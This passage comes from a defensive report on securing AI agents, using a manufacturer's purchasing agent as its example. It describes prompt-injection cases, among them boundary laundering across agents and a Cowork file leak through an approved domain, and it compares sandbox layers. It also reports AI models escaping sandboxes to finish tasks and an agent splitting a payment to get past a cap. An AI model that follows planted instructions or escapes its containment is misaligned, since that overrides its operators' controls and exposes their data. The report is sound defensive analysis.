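*SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) relaxes this separation so that the agent can do more tasks. When the agent requests an invoice, a gateway stores the document and returns a reference number with a short summary, such as the vendor, amount and due date. The agent can propose sending the invoice to an approver, but it cannot open the document or send anything itself. A policy engine approves that exact request, and a separate program checks that nothing has changed before it retrieves the invoice and sends it. If the agent changes the recipient after approval, the program does not send the invoice.

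With GPT-4o mini on AgentDojo, this design cut attack success from 31.5 to 0.6 per cent, while the share of harmless tasks completed fell from 70.1 to 60.8 per cent. That fall is much smaller than the one Garby and colleagues measured for CaMeL's policies, although the models and tasks differ. One reason may be that SecureClaw's agent can adapt its plan to the summaries. But each field in a summary can include up to 512 characters of text, so some outside wording still reaches the planning model. Ma and Schmid also acknowledge that an action can satisfy the policy and still be wrong, for example when the policy is too coarse to rule out the wrong recipient.

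These drawbacks look manageable for routine purchasing, because most orders follow the same few steps and staff can handle the exceptions. They would be much more serious for an agent that researches new packaging materials, since it has to decide what to do next based on what it reads.

### When one agent trusts another's summary

Even with a quarantined reader, other agents may trust a summary more than its source, a danger Anthropic calls "multi-agent trust escalation". A free-text summary can still contain the supplier's instruction.

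Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with three agents, each protected by CaMeL with its policies turned off. One read a database of job applicants, one sent messages, and a coordinator passed work between them. The user asked the agents to send a colleague a summary of the applicants on Slack, and the researchers planted in the database an instruction to email the data to an outside address.

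The database agent and the coordinator both treated the planted text as data, and their plans didn't change. But the coordinator then put the summary, which contained the planted text, in its request to the messaging agent. CaMeL treats requests from an agent's user as trusted, and the coordinator was the messaging agent's user. The messaging agent's planner therefore read the planted instruction as part of the request and added the email to its plan.

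The researchers call this boundary laundering. They also prove that it is possible in any hierarchy of two or more such agents if at least one tool returns untrusted data and a user can ask an agent to pass one tool's output to another. The proof shows only that some request would expose the system, not that every request would.

Boundary laundering was rare in their tests on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded 36.1 per cent of the time against GPT-4.1 and 24.6 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Applying CaMeL to each agent separately cut these rates to 0.5 and 0.4 per cent, and every remaining success involved boundary laundering. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, though this may be more because the attacks are old than because the model is robust.

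The remedy gave agents two separate channels. One carries instructions, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that contains tool output. The other carries data with its labels intact, and the receiving planner cannot read that data. With this change, none of the 949 attacks on each model succeeded. On the industrial tasks, it lowered task completion by a further 3.2 percentage points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models.

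A count of zero in 949 is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.4 per cent. The rule itself is stronger evidence, because it blocks this route whatever the text contains. But the rule is only as reliable as the interpreter that enforces it, and Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that theirs inherits the gap in label tracking that Garby and colleagues found. They have also only shown that the method works for agents arranged in a hierarchy. Extending it to agents that message each other as equals, or share a memory, would need further work.

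The manufacturer can apply the principle without CaMeL. When the purchasing agent reports a quote to the finance department's agent, it should send the four fields and mark them as the supplier's claims. The finance agent should trust them no more than if they had come straight from the supplier. If the finance agent needs the full quote, it can pass the document to its own quarantined reader.

### What still reaches the purchasing agent

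None of these designs can verify that a price is true. The invented quote from a supplier's test agent would pass every format check if it had a real item code and a plausible price. The reader can also make mistakes, and a supplier can cause them by giving one price in the text and another in a footnote.

The manufacturer can avoid misreadings by having suppliers under its standing agreement fill in the four fields themselves, so no model has to interpret their prose. Ordinary software can then compare each price with past orders and the contract, and hold anything unusual for a buyer to review. These checks would catch a price of £38 for a 38p box, but not a supplier that charges 3 per cent too much.

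Some information doesn't fit into fields. A supplier may offer a low price only if the manufacturer returns the pallets, or may warn that a part has failed a safety test. An agent that sees only the four fields would accept the price without knowing about the condition. The manufacturer could add a yes/no field for "other terms" and send quotes marked "yes" to a buyer, but the reader fills in that field too, and a hostile message could cause it to enter "no". A clause in the standing agreement saying that only the fields bind either side would protect better against hidden terms. It would not help with the safety warning, which needs a separate route to a person.

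More elaborate systems have the same difficulty with free text. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) presents COBRA, which checks an agent's web requests and MCP calls. The paper leaves open how COBRA could check the meaning of free text or detect when a valid-looking request would have a harmful effect.

A buyer has to read some of what suppliers write. The software can show the message as plain text, without links or images, and label it as the supplier's wording, but the buyer may still believe a false claim in it. If the buyer pastes a paragraph from it into the purchasing agent, a separate box for quoted material would let the interpreter label that text as the supplier's and keep it away from the planner.

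## Building the sandbox

Splitting the purchasing agent into a reader and an actor works only if something other than the model keeps the reader from acting. A sandbox does this by limiting which files, programs and network addresses an agent can reach, regardless of what the model has read. In *SideKernel*, Prasakis (2026) distinguishes two boundaries: one between the agent and the computer the sandbox runs on, which protects that computer's files and programs, and one between the agent and the network, which stops data from leaking out and protects outsiders from the agent.

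A sandbox can keep agents out of an organisation's own systems but leave them able to harm outsiders over the internet. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, no agent broke into the institute's systems, but agents used their open internet access to send malicious downloads to strangers.

Many people use neither boundary. In an informal survey by Prasakis, fewer than 40 per cent of 68 people who used coding agents ran them in a sandbox. He found respondents through his professional network, a start-up community and his university, so the figure is only a rough indication.

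### What each isolation layer enforces

Every program depends on the kernel, the core of the operating system. To open a file or a network connection, a program sends the kernel a request called a system call. Isolation layers differ mainly in how much of the host computer's kernel an agent can still reach.

An operating-system sandbox, such as Seatbelt on macOS or bubblewrap on Linux, leaves the agent on the ordinary machine, but the kernel blocks some of its requests. In *Sandlock*, Wang and Zheng (2026) built a Linux sandbox that limits which folders a program can read or change, which addresses it can contact and how many processes it can start. It behaved correctly in all ten of their checks. But it relies on the kernel being sound, and they still recommend a small virtual machine for running hostile code from several customers on one computer.

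A container gives a program its own files and its own view of processes and the network, but the program still uses the host's kernel. All containers on a host therefore share any bugs in its kernel, as *Tracekit Box* (2026) points out.

gVisor puts a second kernel, which runs as an ordinary program, between the container and the host. A component called Sentry handles the container's system calls, and another called Gofer handles its file operations. Both can make only a filtered set of calls to the real kernel, according to gVisor (2019). This makes bugs in the real kernel harder to reach, but some applications don't run and each system call takes longer.

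A virtual machine runs its own kernel on simulated hardware. A microVM such as Firecracker simulates only a few devices, so it starts quickly and gives an intruder less to attack. A full virtual machine can run an ordinary desktop system and usually simulates many more devices. In either case, an agent that takes over the kernel inside must still break through the software that runs the virtual machine to reach the host.

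The start-up times in the table come from two papers that measured different things. Wang and Zheng timed only Sandlock and Docker, a common container system, and gave approximate figures for the rest. *Goldilocks Isolation* (2025), which presents a competing system, timed the whole process from creating a virtual machine to starting a container inside it, so its figure for Firecracker is much higher.

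| Layer | Start-up, Wang and Zheng | Start-up, *Goldilocks Isolation* | What a breach exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system sandbox | 6 ms (Sandlock), 30 ms (bubblewrap) | Not tested | Everything the user's account can reach, or the whole machine if the flaw is in the kernel |
| Container (Docker) | 300 ms | 0.57 s | The host and its other containers |
| Container with gVisor | 200 ms | 0.68 s | The same, but the attacker has to get past gVisor's kernel first |
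| MicroVM (Firecracker) | 100 ms | 2.4 s | The host and its other virtual machines, after a flaw in the software that runs them |
| Full virtual machine | Not tested | Not tested | The same, with more simulated devices to attack |

Isolation often accounts for the smaller part of a sandbox's startup time. Sivaraman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Readie*, started a container with three data-analysis packages that were not stored on the machine. It took 17.4 seconds to become ready, including 15.0 seconds to download and unpack the packages. When they restored a saved copy of memory with one package already loaded, the sandbox was ready in 0.29 to 0.42 seconds.

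How much an isolation layer slows an agent after start-up depends on the agent's work. *Caging the Agents* (2026) reports that in one deployment of agents, gVisor added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new connection and 20 to 40 per cent to the time taken to read files in sequence. These delays hardly mattered because the model took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to respond. *A Fresh Look at the Architecture and Performance of Contemporary Isolation Platforms* (2021) found that Docker lost about 10 per cent of network throughput and that gVisor, whose network software was then incomplete, did worse. The purchasing agent spends most of its time waiting for models and suppliers, so any of these layers is fast enough for the manufacturer.

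Stronger layers still need careful configuration. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) found that frontier models reliably escaped from containers that had deliberately been given common configuration mistakes. This does not show that a well-configured, up-to-date container would fail. Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) reports that a model specialised in cybersecurity escaped from an ordinary full virtual machine in a test in August. The model's only goal was to escape and it had hours to work on it, whereas a supplier would first have to persuade the purchasing agent to attempt an escape.

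### Three patterns at Anthropic

Anthropic explained in May 2026 that it uses a different layer for each of its three main agent products. In the chat service claude.ai, Claude runs code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers, where files last for one session. The container protects Anthropic's systems and keeps customers separate from one another. The agent can do little damage to users, but it also can't work on the files on their computers.

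Claude Code runs on a developer's own machine. At first it asked for approval before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network, and developers soon began to approve requests without much thought. Anthropic then added an operating-system sandbox in which the agent can read files and write within the project folder, but has no network access by default. Permission prompts fell by 84 per cent because most actions no longer needed approval, but this figure doesn't measure how many attacks the sandbox prevented.

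Claude Cowork is for office workers, who may be unable to judge whether a command is safe. It uses a full virtual machine that can access only a folder the user selects and a settings folder. In the first version, the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, so nothing outside could grant it an exception. But Cowork stopped working whenever the virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic therefore moved the agent's loop outside the virtual machine and kept only code execution inside.

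Anthropic says this had minimal effect on security, because the virtual machine still restricts the code. It also moved local MCP servers out of the virtual machine, partly because some of them need to work with other programs on the computer. Those servers now have the same access as other software the user installs. A company that adopts a product like this should therefore ask which parts of the agent run inside the sandbox.

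Anthropic recommends matching an agent's isolation to how well its user can supervise it. The purchasing agent works overnight unsupervised, so its limits can't depend on someone reading its commands.

### Fresh or persistent state

Deleting the sandbox after each task removes any files that a hostile message left in it. Readie creates an isolated container from a saved copy for each run and destroys the container afterwards. The saved copy has to be made before the agent reads anything from outside, or every new sandbox would start with the same hostile text.

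Some work has to continue from one session to the next. As a compromise, Sandlock holds an agent's file changes separately until someone accepts or discards them. It can't do the same for network traffic, because nobody can take back a sent message.

### Shared folders and the programs that read them

A mount is a folder on the host computer that the sandbox can access. Cowork offers three modes: read-only, read and write, and read and write without deleting. The last mode prevents some accidents, but an agent can do as much harm by overwriting a contract as by deleting it.

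The software also has to check where a file really is. A shared folder can contain a link to a file elsewhere on the computer, so the software should follow the link before deciding whether to allow access. Order also mattered in three vulnerabilities that outsiders reported in Claude Code between mid-2025 and January 2026. The program could act on a project's settings before asking the user whether to trust the project. Anthropic has since changed Claude Code to read those settings only after the user agrees.

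Folders that an agent can write to carry another risk, because programs outside the sandbox may act on what it writes. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) describes seven case studies of such failures in the coding tools Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity. The security company Pillar presented them at the 2026 Black Hat conference.

In several of the cases, the agent wrote a file it had permission to write, and a trusted program outside the sandbox later ran that file or followed its settings. In another, the agent could ask a background service with wider access to do the work for it. The remaining failures involved a list that identified "safe" commands only by name, and a set of rules that allowed everything its designers had not thought to block.

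Pillar sells a product that monitors these handoffs, but the vendors' responses support its findings. Cohen and colleagues list five of the seven problems as fixed. Google accepted the other two, both in Antigravity, as valid but lowered their priority because it considered them hard to exploit. Ziv Karliner, Pillar's chief executive, argues in SC Media that the security boundary must include every system that can receive, trust or act on an agent's output.

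The same thing could happen in an office if the reader copied a supplier's spreadsheet to a shared folder. A buyer might open it, along with any active content inside, on a computer with full access to company systems. The reader should write only its four-field handoff, which software checks before anything else uses it.

### Secrets and the phishing exercise

An agent can't leak a password it never had. Cowork keeps the user's credentials in the host computer's password store. The virtual machine receives only a limited token for one session, which Anthropic can cancel without affecting the user's own login.

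In the exercise in which an Anthropic researcher tricked a colleague, Claude Code sent the colleague's cloud credentials to an outside address in 24 of 25 runs. The request came from the user, so there was nothing unusual for the model's own defences to catch.

Anthropic concludes that only limits on the agent's environment could reliably have prevented the theft. The agent could not have sent the credentials if they had been out of its reach, or if a network rule had blocked the outside address. Neither limit depends on who wrote the instruction or how reasonable it sounds.

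Both limits are worth having because each can have gaps. The Claude Code sandbox, for example, lets the agent read files outside the project folder, so protection against data theft depends heavily on the network rule.

### Network access and the approved-domain leak

The safest starting point is to give agents no network access, then allow destinations one at a time. Software outside the model has to enforce this restriction. Anthropic's test had no such enforcement when Claude Opus 4.6 entered a stranger's machine in January.

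Approved traffic usually goes through a proxy, a program that checks each outgoing request against a list of permitted destinations. Wang and Zheng call a list of addresses and ports "necessary but not sufficient". A more precise rule also covers what the request does, so that an agent can read one part of a website but not upload anything to it. Most web traffic is encrypted, so the proxy can apply such a rule only if the sandbox is set up to let it decrypt the traffic. Otherwise the proxy can read the address but not the request.

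Anthropic discovered the weakness of checking only addresses when an outsider reported a leak from Cowork. Cowork can't function without Anthropic's service at api.anthropic.com, so that address was on its approved list. In the reported attack, a malicious file in the user's shared folder contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's own Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and used the key to upload them to Anthropic's file storage. The proxy let the files through to the attacker's account because the address was approved.

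The sandbox had enforced its rules correctly, but the rules allowed more than their designers realised. The service at a single address can have many functions and many customers. Anthropic's service, for example, runs the model and stores files at the same address, and anyone with a valid key can use both functions. A rule that checks only the address therefore permits all of those functions for every account, including the attacker's. Anthropic now describes an entry on the allowlist as a "capability grant".

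To fix the leak, Anthropic added a proxy inside the virtual machine that passes requests to Anthropic's service only if they carry that machine's session token. The proxy also blocks request headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch material from elsewhere. It runs inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from any other customer's.

An agent that took over the virtual machine might also be able to tamper with a proxy in that location. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by putting the agent and the software that enforces its rules in separate virtual machines. The processor's hardware isolates the machines from each other and from the host. All the agent's files and network traffic pass through the enforcing machine, which also keeps the logs.

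In a prototype on a development board, this slowed file operations and short network messages by less than 15 per cent, but cut network throughput by 51 to 70 per cent. Airlock also does not guarantee protection against misuse of remote services that the policy permits. An equally broad rule could therefore have allowed the Cowork leak despite the much stronger isolation.

The manufacturer could make the same mistake. Suppose several suppliers keep their product sheets on a public file-sharing site, and the manufacturer adds the site to its list. The purchasing agent can now download the sheets, but it may also be able to upload contract records to a stranger's account on the site. Before approving an address, the manufacturer should check what requests to it can store or change, and whose accounts it accepts.

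Anthropic also advises caution with custom security software. The hypervisor, system-call filters and gVisor all held up in its products, but the proxy it built itself failed. A company with limited time for security reviews should spend much of it on its own rules and connecting software.

### How much weight containment should carry

Anthropic recommends designing containment first and then using training and classifiers to influence what the model does within it. OpenAI similarly advises never relying on a review model alone to prevent something that must not happen automatically. Abdollahi and colleagues go further and treat the agent as potentially malicious, because training and injection detectors cannot guarantee what it will do.

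Attackers can try repeatedly, which is a strong reason for this order. If a model follows one hostile instruction in 1,000, an attacker who keeps trying has a good chance of success. A network rule that correctly blocks an address will still block it on the thousandth attempt. But a mistake in the rule is just as consistent, so once someone had found the opening in Cowork's list, every installation with the same rule was exposed until Anthropic fixed it.

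Containment also doesn't prevent bad decisions about the actions it permits. If the purchasing agent has access to the ordering system, the sandbox will let through foolish orders as well as sensible ones. A well-trained model may detect that a supplier's sudden demand for advance payment makes no sense, and a classifier may stop an action that goes beyond the task. Anthropic uses its auto mode classifier where no suitable environmental limit is available.

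The strength of a sandbox also depends partly on the model inside it. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox just to complete a task, and OpenAI's agents exploited vulnerabilities in their sandbox before attacking Hugging Face. A more capable model may make fewer mistakes but be better at finding a way out. An off-the-shelf virtual machine therefore gives less assurance than it used to, especially for agents that do security work with their usual safeguards turned off.

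For a purchasing agent on a generally released model, containment should still set the limits on money and confidential data. The manufacturer can inspect a list of destinations and test whether the proxy enforces it, but has no comparable way to check how the model will respond to every message. Training and classifiers matter most for the many decisions the sandbox has to leave open.

### Agents whose tools are web services

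Octopus Deploy, which sells software for deploying applications, argues that "sandbox" has little meaning for many business agents. It says a sandbox makes sense for local agents, which employees set up on their own computers, because these agents can run commands and open personal files. Shared agents, which a company builds for a specific task, usually work through web services, and the model itself can only produce text.

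On this view, companies should concentrate on the services, which they already know how to protect with logins, permissions, rate limits and firewalls. Octopus Deploy accepts that someone could call these controls a sandbox, but considers the word a distraction. It also agrees that agent-written scripts need a real sandbox, because they could do almost anything.

The objection holds for orders. When the purchasing agent orders 2,000 boxes, the ordering system makes the change, and restrictions on the agent's own files cannot be used to check whether the company needs them. OpenAI likewise advises placing each control as close as possible to the effect it limits, so a payment system should enforce its own spending threshold.

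The objection is weaker where an agent handles material from strangers. The purchasing agent opens suppliers' attachments, and a flaw in the program that opens them could let a supplier's code run. At Hugging Face, the intruder got in through a dataset that ran as code. Octopus Deploy also leaves aside the risk that a model's text could manipulate people, because a shared agent's output usually goes to software. But the purchasing agent also writes to suppliers' staff and its own company's buyers.

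### A policy for the purchasing agent

The manufacturer can use one sandbox for reading suppliers' material and another for placing orders. The reading sandbox should be a microVM, because it opens files from strangers. The ordering sandbox runs a short program written by the planner and never opens a supplier's file, so a container with gVisor is a reasonable choice.

| Setting | Reading sandbox | Ordering sandbox |
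|---|---|---|
| Read-only mounts | One supplier's message, its attachments and any catalogue pages it links to | The parts list and the list of approved suppliers |
| Writable mounts | One file for the four-field handoff | One temporary folder that no outside program reads |
| Destinations | The model provider's text-generation function | The same function, the price and contract server, the service that carries messages to suppliers, and the ordering system |
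| Secrets | None | None |
| Lifetime | One message, with a limit of five minutes | One order, with a limit of 24 hours |
| What remains afterwards | The handoff, marked as the supplier's claims | The order record and a log, both stored outside the sandbox |

Separate software downloads the catalogue pages before the reader starts, and only from websites that the manufacturer has registered for that supplier. The reader therefore needs no web access. If the reader has not finished after five minutes, the software deletes the sandbox and sends the message to a buyer.

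A proxy outside both sandboxes adds the manufacturer's key to each request to the model provider. It rejects any request that already carries a key, and it blocks the provider's file storage. This closes the kind of opening that exposed files in Cowork.

A hostile attachment that took over the reading sandbox would now have access only to the supplier's own material and a connection to a model, but it could still put a false price in the handoff. The ordering sandbox could also request the wrong contract or place a bad order, because the policy has to let it reach both the contract server and the ordering system.

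## Limiting access to internal tools and data

A sandbox can't stop the purchasing agent from misusing access that the manufacturer gave it on purpose. To reduce the harm from such misuse, the manufacturer has to narrow the access and have its own systems check how the agent uses it.

### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that uses its legitimate authority for someone who lacks it, because that person controls part of the program's input. For example, a supplier can't open the manufacturer's contracts, but if the supplier's message leads the purchasing agent to open one and quote from it, the supplier learns its contents without breaking into anything.

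An organisation's own employees can also misuse its agents. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* describes six months of tests by the company's red team, a group that attacks systems to find their weaknesses. The most common failure was not controlling who could use an agent. Several agents held individual users' credentials but accepted requests from anyone with access to the internal network, so any employee could have used these agents to act with someone else's rights.

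The testers could often extract the credentials as well and use them outside the agent. Agents regularly complied when a tester claimed to be an administrator. Some agents revealed secrets in their chat replies even where network controls blocked outgoing connections. NVIDIA gives no counts, so these findings can't show how many companies have the same weakness.

Agents that ignored unauthorised users were much harder to attack, so the manufacturer should let only its buyers instruct the purchasing agent. The agent still has to process text from suppliers, which could carry an attack, so the manufacturer should also limit the agent's access to what each task requires.

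### One request, step by step

A valid credential may let an agent into a system, but it doesn't establish which actions anyone has authorised. OpenAI recommends issuing access separately for each task. Suppose a buyer wants 2,000 standard boxes for no more than £800. The request could then go through five steps:

1. The buyer signs in through the company's usual login. The software that runs the agent proves its own identity separately.
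2. The company's software creates a task token. This digital record names the buyer, the running copy of the agent, and the purpose and limits of the task, which here is one order of standard boxes from an approved supplier for up to £800.
3. When the agent needs past prices, a broker exchanges the task token for a task-scoped credential. The broker is a separate program outside the sandbox. The new credential can read the price records for that box and nothing else, and it expires after a few minutes. Placing the order will require a different one.
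4. The broker keeps the credential, attaches it to the request and passes back only the answer. The model never sees the credential, so no message can persuade it to reveal one.
5. When the agent places the order, the ordering system checks who is acting, for whom and for what purpose. It then compares the item, supplier and total with the limits of the task.

If a hostile message leads the agent to ask for an unrelated contract, the broker has no credential that opens it. If the agent tries to order 20,000 boxes, the ordering system rejects the order, even though the credential is genuine. If a task needs more access than the buyer foresaw, OpenAI advises pausing it for a new decision and granting any extra access for a limited time.

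The fifth step is probably the hardest for a company with old software, because a system that accepts every order from a valid account can't compare an order with a task. The manufacturer would have to put a gateway in front of the system to make the comparison, and close every other route the agent could use to place an order.

### Standards in progress

Engineers are adapting existing login standards for AI agents. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), written by six people from companies including Amazon Web Services, OpenAI and Okta, explains how to combine these standards. It treats an agent as a workload, the industry's term for a running program. In this approach, each agent gets a single identifier and a short-lived credential that proves the identifier belongs to it.

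Kasselman and colleagues say the model must not have access to any credentials. They also reject using fixed API keys, the long passwords that many programs use to call web services, to identify agents. Such a key works for anyone who holds it, doesn't identify the holder, and usually stays valid for a long time.

The document by Kasselman and colleagues is a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. The IETF's working group on workload identity has adopted the draft, and a successor, draft-ietf-wimse-aims, had replaced it by 9 September 2026. Adoption makes the draft the group's own project, but the IETF has not yet approved it as a standard.

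The July version does not explain how to turn a request in ordinary language into a list of permissions. If a model does this, a vague request could result in broad access. For routine orders, the manufacturer can write the permissions for each type of task in advance and have the buyer choose the type from a menu.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. In February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed that NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) run a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards apply to agents. The proposal drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference listing that describes the project as planned.

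NCCoE's own page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still describes the project only as potential. The page now uses "SI", for "super intelligence", where the proposal used "AI". The centre has published a summary of the comments and is asking whether a demonstration would be the best way to help.

In a post based on those comments, NIST says that many of the problems have troubled identity management for decades. The manufacturer therefore has little reason to wait for a common format. It controls both the agent and the systems the agent uses, so it can introduce short-lived credentials now and adopt a common format later.

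### Stray keys in a healthcare deployment

Keys easily end up where an agent can read them. *Caging the Agents* describes nine OpenClaw agents at a healthcare technology company. An audit found 12 keys in one agent's start-up file, including one for GitHub and one for the service that runs the agents' model. On two machines, any program could read the file that held the agent's credentials.

The audit recorded four serious problems on three of the nine machines, and the company fixed them the same day. Four lesser problems, all involving stray credential or settings files, remained open.

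The company plans to keep all the keys in a broker that runs in its own container beside each agent. The agent sends its request to the broker, which adds the right key, forwards the request and returns the answer. The broker also limits how often the agent can call, where requests can go and how much data they can carry. An attacker who took over the agent could not copy the keys, but could still reach the data behind them through any request the broker accepts.

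The paper doesn't provide evidence of how well the broker works in practice. It describes the full design as a migration target, and the latest machines it lists still stored credentials in files, though with tighter permissions. It also claims results from a 90-day deployment, but its dated steps run from 3 February to 11 March, or about five weeks.

Another agent carried out the audit. It could log in to all nine machines, which made it the most valuable target in the company's fleet. The company records the agent's actions in logs that the agent cannot change. The paper suggests ordinary scanning software as an alternative. That seems a better choice for this job, because finding keys in files takes little judgement and a scanner doesn't follow instructions written in the files.

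### The agent's own identity or the user's permissions

Companies still disagree about whose permissions an agent should use. OpenAI wants agents to have identities separate from those of employees, so that a company can trace and limit what each agent does. NVIDIA advises matching an agent's permissions to those of the user who calls it. Anthropic leaves the question open and expects the answer to combine the two.

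An agent that acts only through its user's account cannot do more than the user could. But a buyer's account may also give the agent access to personnel forms and shared folders unrelated to buying boxes, and the logs would not show whether the buyer or the agent took an action.

An agent with only its own identity has clearer logs and can have much narrower permissions. But when many employees can instruct it, the confused deputy problem recurs, because each of them can use everything the agent has access to, including data their own accounts can't open.

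The manufacturer can combine the two by allowing an action only if the agent's permissions, the user's permissions and the task all cover it. A junior buyer with a £500 limit could not use the agent to place a £1,500 order. A senior buyer could not use it to change a contract, because the agent lacks permission. The IETF draft also keeps both identities. The agent authenticates as itself, and systems take account of the user who delegated the task and log that user's identity.

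Sometimes an agent acts when no user is present. If low stock triggers an order at two in the morning, the manufacturer needs a named employee who is responsible for the standing instruction and whose limits apply to it.

Instructions that arrive through other people's documents are harder to attribute to a particular person. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to read their emails and do the tasks it finds there. The tasks come from whoever wrote the emails, but the agent may carry them out with the user's rights. The purchasing agent should never accept such a request, because any supplier could then give it tasks by email.

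### Limits by record, field and purpose

Most tasks need access to only a small part of a database. *Caging the Agents* warns that an agent could return unrestricted patient data if nothing limits which rows and columns it can read, although the paper's four layers of defence don't include such limits. The manufacturer can apply row and column limits to its own price and contract server.

To order boxes, the agent needs their price history and the contracts of the three suppliers it will ask for quotes. The server can refuse access to all other records. The agent needs only a few fields from each contract, such as the agreed price, delivery terms and expiry date. The server should return only those fields, because the full contract may include rebates and terms that would help a competitor.

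Limits on how the agent uses data are harder to enforce. The agent may use one supplier's price to judge another's quote, but it must not repeat that price to the other supplier. The server cannot track a figure after releasing it. Labels like those in CaMeL can follow the figure through the agent's program. A simpler method is to give each step its own credential. The step that compares quotes can read past prices but can't send messages, while the step that writes to suppliers receives only figures that a buyer has released.

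Limits on individual records can also miss what an agent collects over time. Forrester's *Does Your ‘Agent Governance’ End Up Governing Everything But The Agent Itself?* describes a customer support agent that looks up 200 customers one by one. It has permission for each lookup, but together they give it a customer database that no employee could export. The manufacturer's server can detect this kind of collection by counting how many different contracts the agent opens for each task, since an agent handling an order that should involve three contracts has no reason to open a tenth.

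Permission to read should be separate from permission to write. Anthropic points out that a company can deploy an agent with read-only access to a database far more widely than one that can change live data. The purchasing agent needs to write only to the messaging service and the ordering system. If it can't change the price records or the list of approved suppliers, it can't add a supplier's false claim to the manufacturer's reference data.

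### Tools as grants of capability

OpenAI recommends treating every tool connection as giving the agent capabilities. A single service may let an agent search records, change them, send them to outsiders and manage other users' accounts, so the organisation should approve each of these functions separately.

A registry of approved tools can record who owns each function, what effect it should have and which agents may use it. A gateway then blocks any call to a function that isn't in the registry. This stops agents from using unapproved tools they discover, which reduces their exposure to poisoned tools.

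Some tools give an agent much more access than others. NVIDIA considers the ability to run arbitrary code the highest-impact risk in an agent that others can reach. It advises avoiding command-line tools wherever possible, because an agent can use a command line in place of almost any tool the company has withheld. The purchasing agent doesn't need one. Its planner writes programs in a restricted language, and those programs can only call registered functions.

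A tool's description is weak evidence of what the tool does. In an example from Adam and colleagues, a tool described only as writing a file also sends usage statistics to an outside server. They propose analysing a tool's code in advance to list everything the tool can do to files and the network. Before each call, software on the user's side compares that list with what the task allows. Small sandboxes inside the tool then enforce finer limits, such as which folder it may write to.

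Adam and colleagues tested a prototype on three scenarios, each with a harmless and a harmful version. The prototype allowed all three harmless versions and blocked all three harmful ones. A fixed sandbox around the whole tool server handled only three of the six cases correctly.

The test was small. The researchers designed the scenarios themselves and assumed that a correct policy already existed for each request. The prototype also works only on tools written in Rust. Many tools are written in Python or JavaScript, where this kind of analysis is less reliable.

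In the meantime, the manufacturer can pin each local tool to the version it reviewed and review each update before installing it. For a remote tool, the manufacturer's gateway can store a fingerprint of the approved description and input format, and block the tool pending review if either changes. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) suggests a similar check for agents, where software compares the agent's current definition with the registered one before each task.

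The fingerprint won't reveal a change in a tool's code if the description stays the same. Anthropic advises companies to treat remote tools outside its reviewed directory as untrusted, and to test them first on made-up data in an isolated environment. The manufacturer could repeat the test from time to time and keep confidential records away from those tools.

Tools also need testing in combination. Adam and colleagues saw Claude Haiku 4.5 copy a settings file containing a secret key into a project and later publish the project on GitHub, which leaked the key. The user had asked for both steps, and both tools worked as expected.

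### Rules that judge whole sequences

Forrester gives the example of a company that caps each transaction at $1,000. An agent that is asked to pay $5,000 makes five payments of $1,000. Each payment passes the check, so the company pays the full $5,000 despite its cap. The agent doesn't need a hostile instruction to do this.

Ordinary access control rarely takes earlier actions into account. Kaptein and colleagues propose rules that do. Before each action, a policy engine outside the agent considers the agent's identity, the steps it has taken so far, the action it proposes, and a shared record of what the company's other agents have done. Each rule gives a score from 0 to 1 for the probability that the action would break it. The engine combines the scores as follows:

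v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂) … (1 − πₙ)

Here π₁ to πₙ are the scores from the n rules, and v is the probability that the action breaks at least one of them.

Suppose the purchasing agent is about to send a message to a supplier. One rule scores outgoing messages by the most sensitive record the agent has read. The agent has read a contract at level 3 on a four-level scale, so this score is 0.75. Another rule guards against runaway tasks by scoring the share of permitted steps the agent has used. The agent has taken 20 of 100 steps, so this score is 0.2. The combined score is 1 − (0.25 × 0.8) = 0.8. If the manufacturer requires approval above 0.5, a buyer has to approve the message before the agent can send it. If the agent had read nothing sensitive, the combined score would have been 0.2 and the agent could have sent the message without approval.

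The formula is exact only if the rules fail independently, and Kaptein and colleagues list calibrating risk scores as an open problem. A score of 0.8 is therefore better for ranking actions than for estimating how often they go wrong. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments.

Kaptein and colleagues expect most rules to be simpler yes-or-no tests, such as whether the agent has a recorded approval before it contacts an outsider. For these tests, the engine needs to remember only a few facts about each task. Kaptein and colleagues also require that the same inputs always produce the same decision, so that an auditor can reproduce it later. A language model acting as judge may not meet that requirement.

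According to Forrester, some vendors of process software prevent the split payment by tying each payment to an invoice and allowing only one payment per invoice, however many copies of the agent are running. The software can do this without analysing the agent's plan. But a supplier could split its bill into five invoices, so the manufacturer should tie each order to something suppliers can't create, such as an internal request for parts. The daily total in the ordering system would limit the damage if someone split the internal requests too.

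Software can also check a plan before it runs. Forrester notes that this works only if the agent doesn't change the plan afterwards, which rules out many flexible agents. The purchasing agent suits this check because its planner writes the whole program before any model reads a quote. A checker can count the orders in the program and see whether any figure from a contract would go into a message.

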